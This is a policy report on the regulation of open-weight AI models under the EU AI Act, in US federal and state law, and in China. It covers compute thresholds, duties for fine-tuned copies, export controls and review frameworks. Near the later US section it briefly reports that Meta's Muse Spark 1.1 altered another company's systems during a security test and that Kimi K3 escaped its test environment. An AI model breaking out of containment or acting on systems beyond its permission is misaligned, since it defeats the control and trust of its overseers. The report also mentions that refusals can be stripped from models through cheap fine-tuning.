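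For example, a Canadian startup might release a model with 8 billion weights for free under Apache 2.0. Training it on 5 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for the model to count as general-purpose but only about a fortieth of the systemic-risk threshold. The startup must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, and cooperate with the Commission if contacted.

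A Korean company publishes a model with 400 billion weights under the same licence. Training used 20 trillion tokens and about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times the threshold, so the company has the same duties as if the model were closed, including the two kinds of documentation and a representative in the EU.

A Dutch insurer then fine-tunes the Korean model on a billion tokens of its own documents. This takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of the original compute, so the insurer has no duties as a provider of the model. It does have duties for what it builds, such as ensuring that a chatbot tells customers they are talking to a machine. Because the Korean company has lost the waiver, the insurer can demand documentation from it. If the insurer believes the company has broken the rules, it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream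 providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

The insurer would become a provider only if it trained the model on more than about 6.7 trillion tokens. If it could not find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the limit would be about 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Duty | Canadian startup | Korean company | Dutch insurer | Insurer above the one-third limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
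| Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | Waived | Yes | No | Yes, for its changes |
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the data it added |
| EU representative, if based outside the EU | Waived | Yes | No | Not needed, as it is in the EU |
| Notifying the Commission, testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents and security | No | Yes | No | Yes, for the modified model |

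### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025. For those that sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code and may reduce a fine in recognition of their efforts. Developers that do not sign must explain how they comply by other means, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

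According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model. This is realistic, but it makes the decision to publish much more important. The Act requires a developer to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks for as long as the model is in use, but once the weights are public, the developer can do little more than issue warnings and better versions.

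Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. All of these except Anthropic have published open-weight models, which are central to the business of Mistral, a French company. X, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, so it would have to justify Muse Spark Open by other means if that model passes the threshold. Soares gives only examples of signatories, none of them Chinese. If no Chinese developer has signed, the Code leaves out most of the companies behind the strongest open models.

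### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It left the waivers for open models and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products. It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the Code and give it general validity across the EU, so signing the Code remains voluntary.

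The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the underlying model's developer or by another company in its group. National authorities usually supervise systems that unrelated companies build on open models. Regulators in many countries could therefore supervise systems built on the same popular open model.

The most important change for open developers is a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the ban by releasing a system intended for this purpose. Releasing a system without reasonable safeguards also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The ban applies even to systems released under a free licence, because Article 2(12) does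 not exempt prohibited systems.

The legislators considered open releases. If users find a way round the safeguards, the developer must respond with measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. An open developer may need only to publish a corrected version. The regulation also lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard, which suits open models because developers do it before release.

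The ban is less clear about the most common form of abuse, in which someone adapts an open image generator using photographs of one person. If that counts as a significant technical change, the original developer may not be liable. The person who makes the pictures is liable, but the Act does not cover purely private use. Criminal law can still apply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

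The Commission used these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU. The Commission did not name the recipients, and as far as is publicly known it had not fined any model developer by early December.

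The requests matter to open developers because the training summary is one of the two documents these developers must still produce. A company that has published its weights will also find it hard to answer a question about monitoring after release.

The Commission has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a supporting panel of 60 independent experts. Soares reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early and focus on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission also faces political pressure against doing so. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies.

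### The burden on open developers

inno3, a French open-source consultancy, calls the exclusion of open AI "largely formal", because the copyright policy and training summary remain. These duties fall on models, which Article 2(12) never excluded, but the complaint has some force. A small team without lawyers has to track who has refused to let others use their work and write an account of its data that satisfies the Commission.

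The Commission replies that published weights don't provide this information. It also changed the 10²³ threshold after a consultation, because it had decided that its earlier examples included university and non-profit research models that were not typical of the models it meant to regulate. The Swiss team behind Apertus met similar demands, although it had public money and a national supercomputer. For a typical open model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the remaining duties seem modest.

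Above the threshold, the burden is much heavier, because a developer that gives its model away has to pay for the same tests as one that sells access. But giving away a dangerous model does not make it safer, and developers of open models have rarely done this testing voluntarily. The main exception is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

### Altered copies and foreign developers

Critics who worry about safety can point to the one-third rule, which covers only modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning that costs less than a dollar can weaken a model's refusals without meeting that threshold. The Commission's wider principle could cover such fine-tuning if it significantly changes the model's systemic risk.

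The guidelines partly answer this by setting the limit where the Commission thinks the original developer can no longer foresee how a modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee modifications below that limit, including the removal of safeguards, and assess them before publishing the model. On this reading, something like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss would be a normal part of compliance, though the Commission has not said it is required.

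The rule still leaves nobody responsible for an altered copy. If an anonymous user uploads a version of the Korean company's model with its refusals removed, the change falls far below the one-third limit, so the user does not become the model's provider. Neither does a website that merely hosts the file. The Commission could order the Korean company to withdraw the original, but that would not delete existing copies.

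A foreign developer is easier to identify but may be hard to punish. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. Under Article 54, the representative must resign and inform the AI Office if it believes the developer is breaking the rules. A company with no European assets or customers could still ignore a fine.

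The EU has more influence over the companies that use the model. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a European company that builds the model into a product replaces the developer as the model's provider. The company would have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen. Most companies would probably choose another model, so the rule gives developers who want European business a reason to comply. The rule has no effect on a developer that neither excludes the EU nor cares about selling there, or on someone who downloads the weights for private use.

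## How has United States policy on open models changed?

The European Union has set out its treatment of open models in a statute, but the United States has no federal equivalent. US policy has come from executive orders, agency rules and state laws, and a new president can cancel the first two without Congress. Federal officials have changed course several times since 2023. They have never stopped American developers from publishing weights, but their reasons for allowing it and their attitude to Chinese models have changed.

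### The 2023 order and NTIA's advice

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report it to the government, along with the results of safety tests and how they protected the weights from theft. Biden asked only for advice on models that anyone could download. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took on the task.

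Some members of Congress were more inclined to act. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the open source AI debate* notes that policymakers have often favoured closed models because they assumed these were safer. In May 2024 a House committee approved a bill that would have made it easier for the president to limit exports of AI models to foreign adversaries. Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs* reports that both parties overwhelmingly supported the bill, but it did not become law.

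NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. It considered whether the government should restrict publication, promote it, or monitor the field and prepare to act later, and recommended the third. NTIA judged that the evidence was not yet enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider restricting access to a model's weights if the model crossed them.

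NTIA's advice was sensible given how little anyone had measured by then, but it depended on later officials to keep monitoring. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, which ended the companies' duty to report. Some monitoring continued. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. CAISI now measures how far Chinese open models trail closed American ones. But it has published no threshold at which a result would lead to a restriction, so the last step of NTIA's plan is missing.

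### SB 1047 and responsibility for modified copies

California's legislators did not want to wait, and in late August 2024, a month after NTIA's report, they passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

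The bill also made developers responsible for much of what other people did to their models. A developer's duty of care extended to the model's "derivatives", which included exact copies and copies that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more compute than that, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new model.

SB 1047 set its compute limit for fine-tuning at 30% of 10²⁶ operations, close to the one-third that the European Commission chose a year later. The EU guidelines only imply that a developer should foresee what fine-tuning below the limit might do to its model, while SB 1047 would have made this an explicit duty. Before publishing weights, a company would have had to consider what its model could do after someone spent a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards.

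Supporters pointed out that reasonable care is an ordinary legal standard and does not require a guarantee. Opponents, including Meta and OpenAI, feared that the requirement would discourage open releases, since a developer cannot watch or correct copies on other people's computers and could not be sure what a court would expect. The bill's shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have prevented developers from publishing weights, although critics often claimed it would. The bill also would not have covered any open model of the time. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was below the bill's threshold.

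Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted models by size and cost, though a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objections did not concern the position of open developers, so the veto left unresolved who is responsible for an altered copy of a model.

### The export rule of January 2025

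A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers with different limits on imports of advanced AI chips from the United States. It also introduced the first export control written specifically for model weights. A company would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to most countries.

The department exempted published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. The rule also released any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download one that is equally good. The control would therefore have applied to fewer and fewer closed models as open models improved. The exemption for published weights had the awkward result that a company might need a licence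 to store its weights in a data centre in a restricted country, but would not need one to publish them to the whole world.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. Neither reason concerned open models, and the withdrawal also covered the rule's control on closed weights.

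### The AI Action Plan

DeepSeek's R1 persuaded many people in Washington that the world might come to depend on Chinese open models, and the White House responded with its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. NTIA had earlier asked whether open weights were too dangerous to allow, but the White House now wanted more of them, arguing that they could become global standards in business and research and so had geostrategic value. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes this as a shift from closed models and notes that China's own plan also calls for open ones.

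The plan also gave familiar practical reasons for using open models, such as independence from suppliers and protecting sensitive data. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and proposed that the government create a "supportive environment" for open models. Startups and universities would get easier access to computing power through a better rental market and an existing national programme for researchers. NTIA, which a year earlier had been studying whether to restrict open models, was to encourage small businesses to adopt them.

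None of this was binding, and the plan set aside no money to train an American open model. Sixteen months later, the House committees found that the United States still had no open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

### What California and New York ask of open developers

State legislators kept working on the dangers of AI. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, and replaced SB 1047's duty of care with a duty to publish information.

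SB 53 makes no exception for open models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. An open developer must therefore publish the same kind of report on release as a closed one. Companies with group revenue above $500 million a year must meet further requirements, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Meta is well above that level, while Ai2, a non-profit, is far below it and has not trained a model with anything near 10²⁶ FLOP.

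The law's definition of catastrophic risk contains a marginal-risk test. A developer need not count information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than another AI model, such as an encyclopaedia. Excluding other models avoids the problem of small increases in risk that accumulate, because a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to one published last month.

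New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The stricter version they had passed in June would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
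|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publishing safety information | Publishing safety information |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No | No |
| Duty for copies that others modify | Yes, up to a limit | None specifically | None specifically |
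| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

For open developers, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are a large change from SB 1047. They allow a company to publish a dangerous model as long as it describes the danger honestly. The laws make it harder to release such a model quietly, which may embarrass a large company into holding back, but they offer less protection against a developer that doesn't mind the publicity.

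The Trump administration has tried to discourage state laws of this kind. In December 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some funding under a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Six months later, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the effort had stalled in the courts.

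### Two orders in June 2026

Federal interest in testing AI models revived in spring 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found software flaws faster than companies could fix them, and officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". AI companies had argued that mandatory tests would hold them back while Chinese competitors faced none, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

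He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and face no penalty if they decline. The order also set up a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury and several security agencies, to check reported software flaws and coordinate repairs. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", and the tests used for that decision may be secret (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

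Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did use compulsion, issuing the export-control directive that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone until the end of the month. The Commerce Department had dropped its general rule on closed weights a year earlier, but the government could still restrict particular closed models by direct order.

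Both measures could work only while the developer still had sole control of the weights. Anthropic could comply because all users accessed the models through its own service or a partner's. A similar directive to Moonshot after 27 July would not have affected the copies of Kimi K3 that other companies already held.

### The reported plan to restrict Chinese open models

According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some administration officials suggested in July that the government was about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of closed American models.

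People outside government disagreed about whether such restrictions would be wise. CNAS argued for testing and restricting Chinese models, and pointed to their weak safeguards. One DeepSeek model complied with every request that CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Brookings opposed a ban, arguing that it would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compared a ban to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have left buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese brands have quickly come to dominate other countries' markets.

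The comparison with cars has limits, because people can quickly modify an open model and give away copies, which they can't do with a car. But it fits the economic half of the question well. CNAS's evidence concerns safeguards that a determined user could also remove from an American open model. Weak safeguards are a better argument against a company using a model in customer service without further protection than against the model being available at all.

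The industry campaigned against any restriction, and MacCarthy credits Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association with leading the campaign. The open letter on open weights appeared that month. Jensen Huang met the president, the Treasury secretary and the Commerce secretary in the last week of July. The administration announced no restrictions.

### The August framework

On Tuesday 4 August, officials showed the framework that the June order had called for to a group of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Companies that were not invited were not briefed. The White House did not plan to publish the document, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended.

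According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. The definition excludes open models, and under another clause no part of the framework may be read as restricting open models after their release. During the 30-day review, the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies share the review, and they asked companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

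People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

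Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. Those reasons might justify hiding the tests, since a developer could train its model to pass them. They are poor reasons for hiding the definition of a covered model, because a company that has never seen the definition cannot tell whether its models are covered.

### Should open models have been left out?

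A common argument for the exclusion is that a review would be pointless, because officials would examine a model with its safeguards in place and anyone could remove them after release. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that users can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or a developer's own fine-tuning service. This reply understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can still intervene.

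A better reply is that reviewers can test what the model is able to do once its safeguards have been removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing it. Such a test is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't take back the weights after release. The framework's physical precautions aren't an obstacle either, since an open model's weights are as secret as a closed model's until release.

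MacCarthy also argues that an open model can misbehave in ordinary use just as a closed one can. In August Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems after a contractor's mistake let it reach the internet during a security test. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from tests just because it would be open. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but it did not break into anyone else's systems.

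The exclusion may help smaller developers by sparing them the delay and expense of a review. But Nolan found that some open-weight companies were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. A voluntary review open to all developers would remove that worry with little downside.

The hardest problem is that the strongest open models are Chinese. A voluntary American scheme gives DeepSeek no reason to take part, and including open models in it would mainly affect companies such as Meta and Nvidia. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of selling in the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. He thinks this would also give Washington leverage in the AI safety talks that the United States and China had scheduled to begin in September. His proposal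 would work only if the United States could enforce a ban on models that fail.

Despite the exclusion, officials can still examine open models in other ways. For example, CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. However, CAISI can only report its findings and had no power to delay the release.

Mitchell reported on 5 August that officials had told companies they were considering bringing open-weight models into the framework. The administration had not announced this change by early December. It has not promised to publish the framework or any amendments, so it could have made the change privately. Under the reported definition, Meta's closed Muse Wonder could have qualified for review in October if officials considered it state of the art, but Muse Spark Open could not.

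### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) in Congress on 27 August 2026. The bill would turn part of the Action Plan into law. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) describes two main tasks for the Commerce Department.

The department would have to support American open models by identifying what keeps people from using them, working with companies and startups, and developing policies to help them compete at home and abroad. It would also have to assess the leading open and closed models from "foreign adversaries", including their risks to personal and business data, supply chain security, accuracy, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and whether they help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The department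 would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

The bill would not ban any model. Its most useful product might be a public comparison, because a company choosing between Qwen and gpt-oss has to piece together evidence from CAISI's occasional reports, private tests and advertising. Regular official comparisons would also provide some of the evidence that NTIA wanted in 2024.

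To qualify for support, an open model must come from US persons, and the bill excludes models developed or made available by covered nations or entities they control. The rule is clear for an American model like Olmo or a Chinese one like K3, but not for the many models that combine American and Chinese work. R1 1776, for example, is a Chinese model retrained by Perplexity, an American company. Supporting such models could promote Chinese technology under American names, while excluding them would rule out much of what American startups build.

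A subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade approved the bill on 1 September, five days after Evans introduced it. No further action has been reported, and the legislation tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it as still in committee. The full Energy and Commerce Committee, the House and the Senate would all have to pass it before 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse.

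### What the House committees recommended

The chairmen of the two House committees that had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published 12 recommendations on 20 November. They wanted to avoid repeating what happened with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but rural phone companies kept buying its cheap equipment, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

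The chairmen first propose that the government help build an American alternative. Developers of open-weight models would get public computing power and shared evaluation facilities, and federal agencies would be expected to buy the resulting models. Approved developers would also get lawful access to closed American frontier models for training, which in effect means permission to distil them. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, considers this the best idea in the report and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it, because they would be helping to train cheaper competitors.

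The chairmen also recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, already keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems. A bipartisan group had proposed a wider government ban in June 2025, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).

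The chairmen also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and components inside a product. Yeni Şafak describes further proposals for a channel to share intelligence on AI threats, an independent board to investigate serious incidents, and closer examination of American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers. The chairmen want officials to evaluate Chinese models systematically, which would partly fill the gap in the August framework.

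The evidence for these measures is uneven. The chairmen cite attacks on several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the intruder reportedly used a DeepSeek model inside a Chinese hacking tool. A ban on Chinese models in American offices would not have prevented these attacks, because the danger came from criminals with access to open weights. The committees did not establish that the three American companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks to such firms, since any model, whoever made it, could have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss.

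Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that companies will always neglect security when a product is cheaper (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash's precautions are evidence against this claim, although the company knew that Congress was watching.

The bill of materials is the most defensible of the restrictive proposals, because it helps whether or not the danger comes from Chinese models. A hospital that learns of a flaw in an open model needs to know whether its suppliers use it. The ban on federal use costs little if American alternatives are adequate, and for most government work they probably are. Removing Chinese models from privately owned infrastructure would be more expensive, and the chairmen's finding that there is no comparable American model suggests that one should be available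 first. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) similarly describes the aim of American strategy as sparing companies a choice between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones.

The investigation has already had some effect, even without a new law. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

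### What the new Congress may take up

Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January because Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The party took at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies, but none of their leading bills deals mainly with open models. The effect on open developers will therefore depend on how the general bills define their terms.

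The most developed of these is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Companies that train frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the lightest duties would fall on firms that only use other companies' tools, a group that should include most businesses that download an open model. The bill grew out of a June draft whose binding rules applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar test would include Meta and exclude most smaller open developers.

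Obernolte and Trahan disagree about whether the bill should override state laws. As introduced, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan is rewriting it to let states keep stricter laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. If her version passes, developers of open models will still have to follow California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act wherever those laws are stricter than the federal one.

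Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that raises the question of open weights more sharply. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator offering one to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

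A developer that gives its weights away would seldom earn that much from one model, so the bill would probably leave out most open models. If an open model did qualify, its developer could shut down its own service but not other people's copies. California's legislators faced the same problem in SB 1047 and limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. If it isn't, he can reintroduce it in January, when his party will control the House agenda.

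Members of both parties already agree on restricting China's access to advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Chinese companies trained several of the strongest open-weight models on such chips, so these measures could slow the supply of new open models more than any rule about publishing weights.

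## Why does China promote open models, and what limits are emerging?

The US Congress can restrict who uses Chinese models in America, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot decide whether to publish new ones, and the Chinese government can overrule them. Beijing has encouraged open releases for years, but in the second half of 2026 both officials and developers began to attach conditions to them.

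### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

DeepSeek became famous abroad because it released R1 for free. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that other Chinese startups learned from its success how much attention an open release can bring when they are looking for investors and staff. Foreign developers who build on Alibaba's Qwen may also buy Alibaba's cloud services.

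A shortage of chips is another reason to release models openly. American export controls limit how many chips a Chinese developer can buy, and it needs them both to train its next model and to answer customers' requests. If it publishes the weights, foreign hosts can serve some of the demand on their own machines. Wu Yanjun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described DeepSeek's approach as making up for weaker hardware with better software, spreading the results through open release, and putting the surrounding ecosystem first (Wu 2025, *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考*).

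Competition at home also encourages Chinese companies to release open models. A company with a middling closed model has to sell it against free models of similar quality.

The commercial case for open models is uncertain, though. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found several ways to earn money from open weights but doubted that all of them would last. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), some Chinese developers were already moving away from open release by April 2026, and DeepSeek went against the trend by publishing V4 under the MIT licence. Insiders told Chinese reporters that DeepSeek had postponed work on image generation for lack of cash and computing power, and had begun to seek outside funding to train larger models and keep its staff. New investors may want income that free weights don't bring. Moonshot has responded to this problem with a stricter licence,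 and Alibaba by withholding the weights of its latest flagship model.

### Xi Jinping's speech and what it promised

On 17 July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some listeners took this as a promise that China would continue to release open models.

Webster thinks accounts of Xi's speech that focus on openness leave out half of it. Xi offered four views on AI. The first was about openness and the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. He closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" had already appeared in China's 2017 national AI plan. Chinese leaders have long paired development with security, and the country's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, gives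 the two equal emphasis. Mandarin generally uses one word for both security and safety. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them.

China promotes open models because they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may win some goodwill, and undercut the high prices of American companies at a time when Washington is restricting China's access to chips. *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), a policy brief on the Commerce Ministry's website, urged officials to use the open-source trend to spread AI more widely and equally. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang read the middle of Xi's speech, about inclusiveness and the variety of world cultures, as an appeal to developing countries.

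Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind about open models, because the police can trace most people who try to reach a large audience online, and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that a cyberattack on Chinese interests would do so. Beijing chose not to stop the release of Kimi K3, whose hacking ability was still well behind that of the best American models.

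### Rules for services and rules for files

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public needs official clearance and must keep prohibited content out of its answers. But the 2023 regulation exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A company in Hangzhou can therefore upload weights to Hugging Face without the approval it would need to put the same model in a Chinese phone app. The rules apply to anyone who later uses those weights to build a public service in China, but not to a host in Brazil.

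Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Chinese companies treated their releases on foreign platforms as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals. Developers keep some control after release by training political restrictions into the weights, but foreign users can remove these with further training, as Perplexity did with R1.

China's labelling rules have the same gap. Since September 2025, services there have had to mark AI-generated text, pictures and video. A host can add the mark as the model produces its output, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can skip this step and strip any mark the developer built into the weights.

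### The export controls proposed in October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14, including technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence for the other 26, including AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

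For large models, the licence requirement would cover the weights and private material such as checkpoints, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model qualifies by passing any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train
- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, on any of several measures

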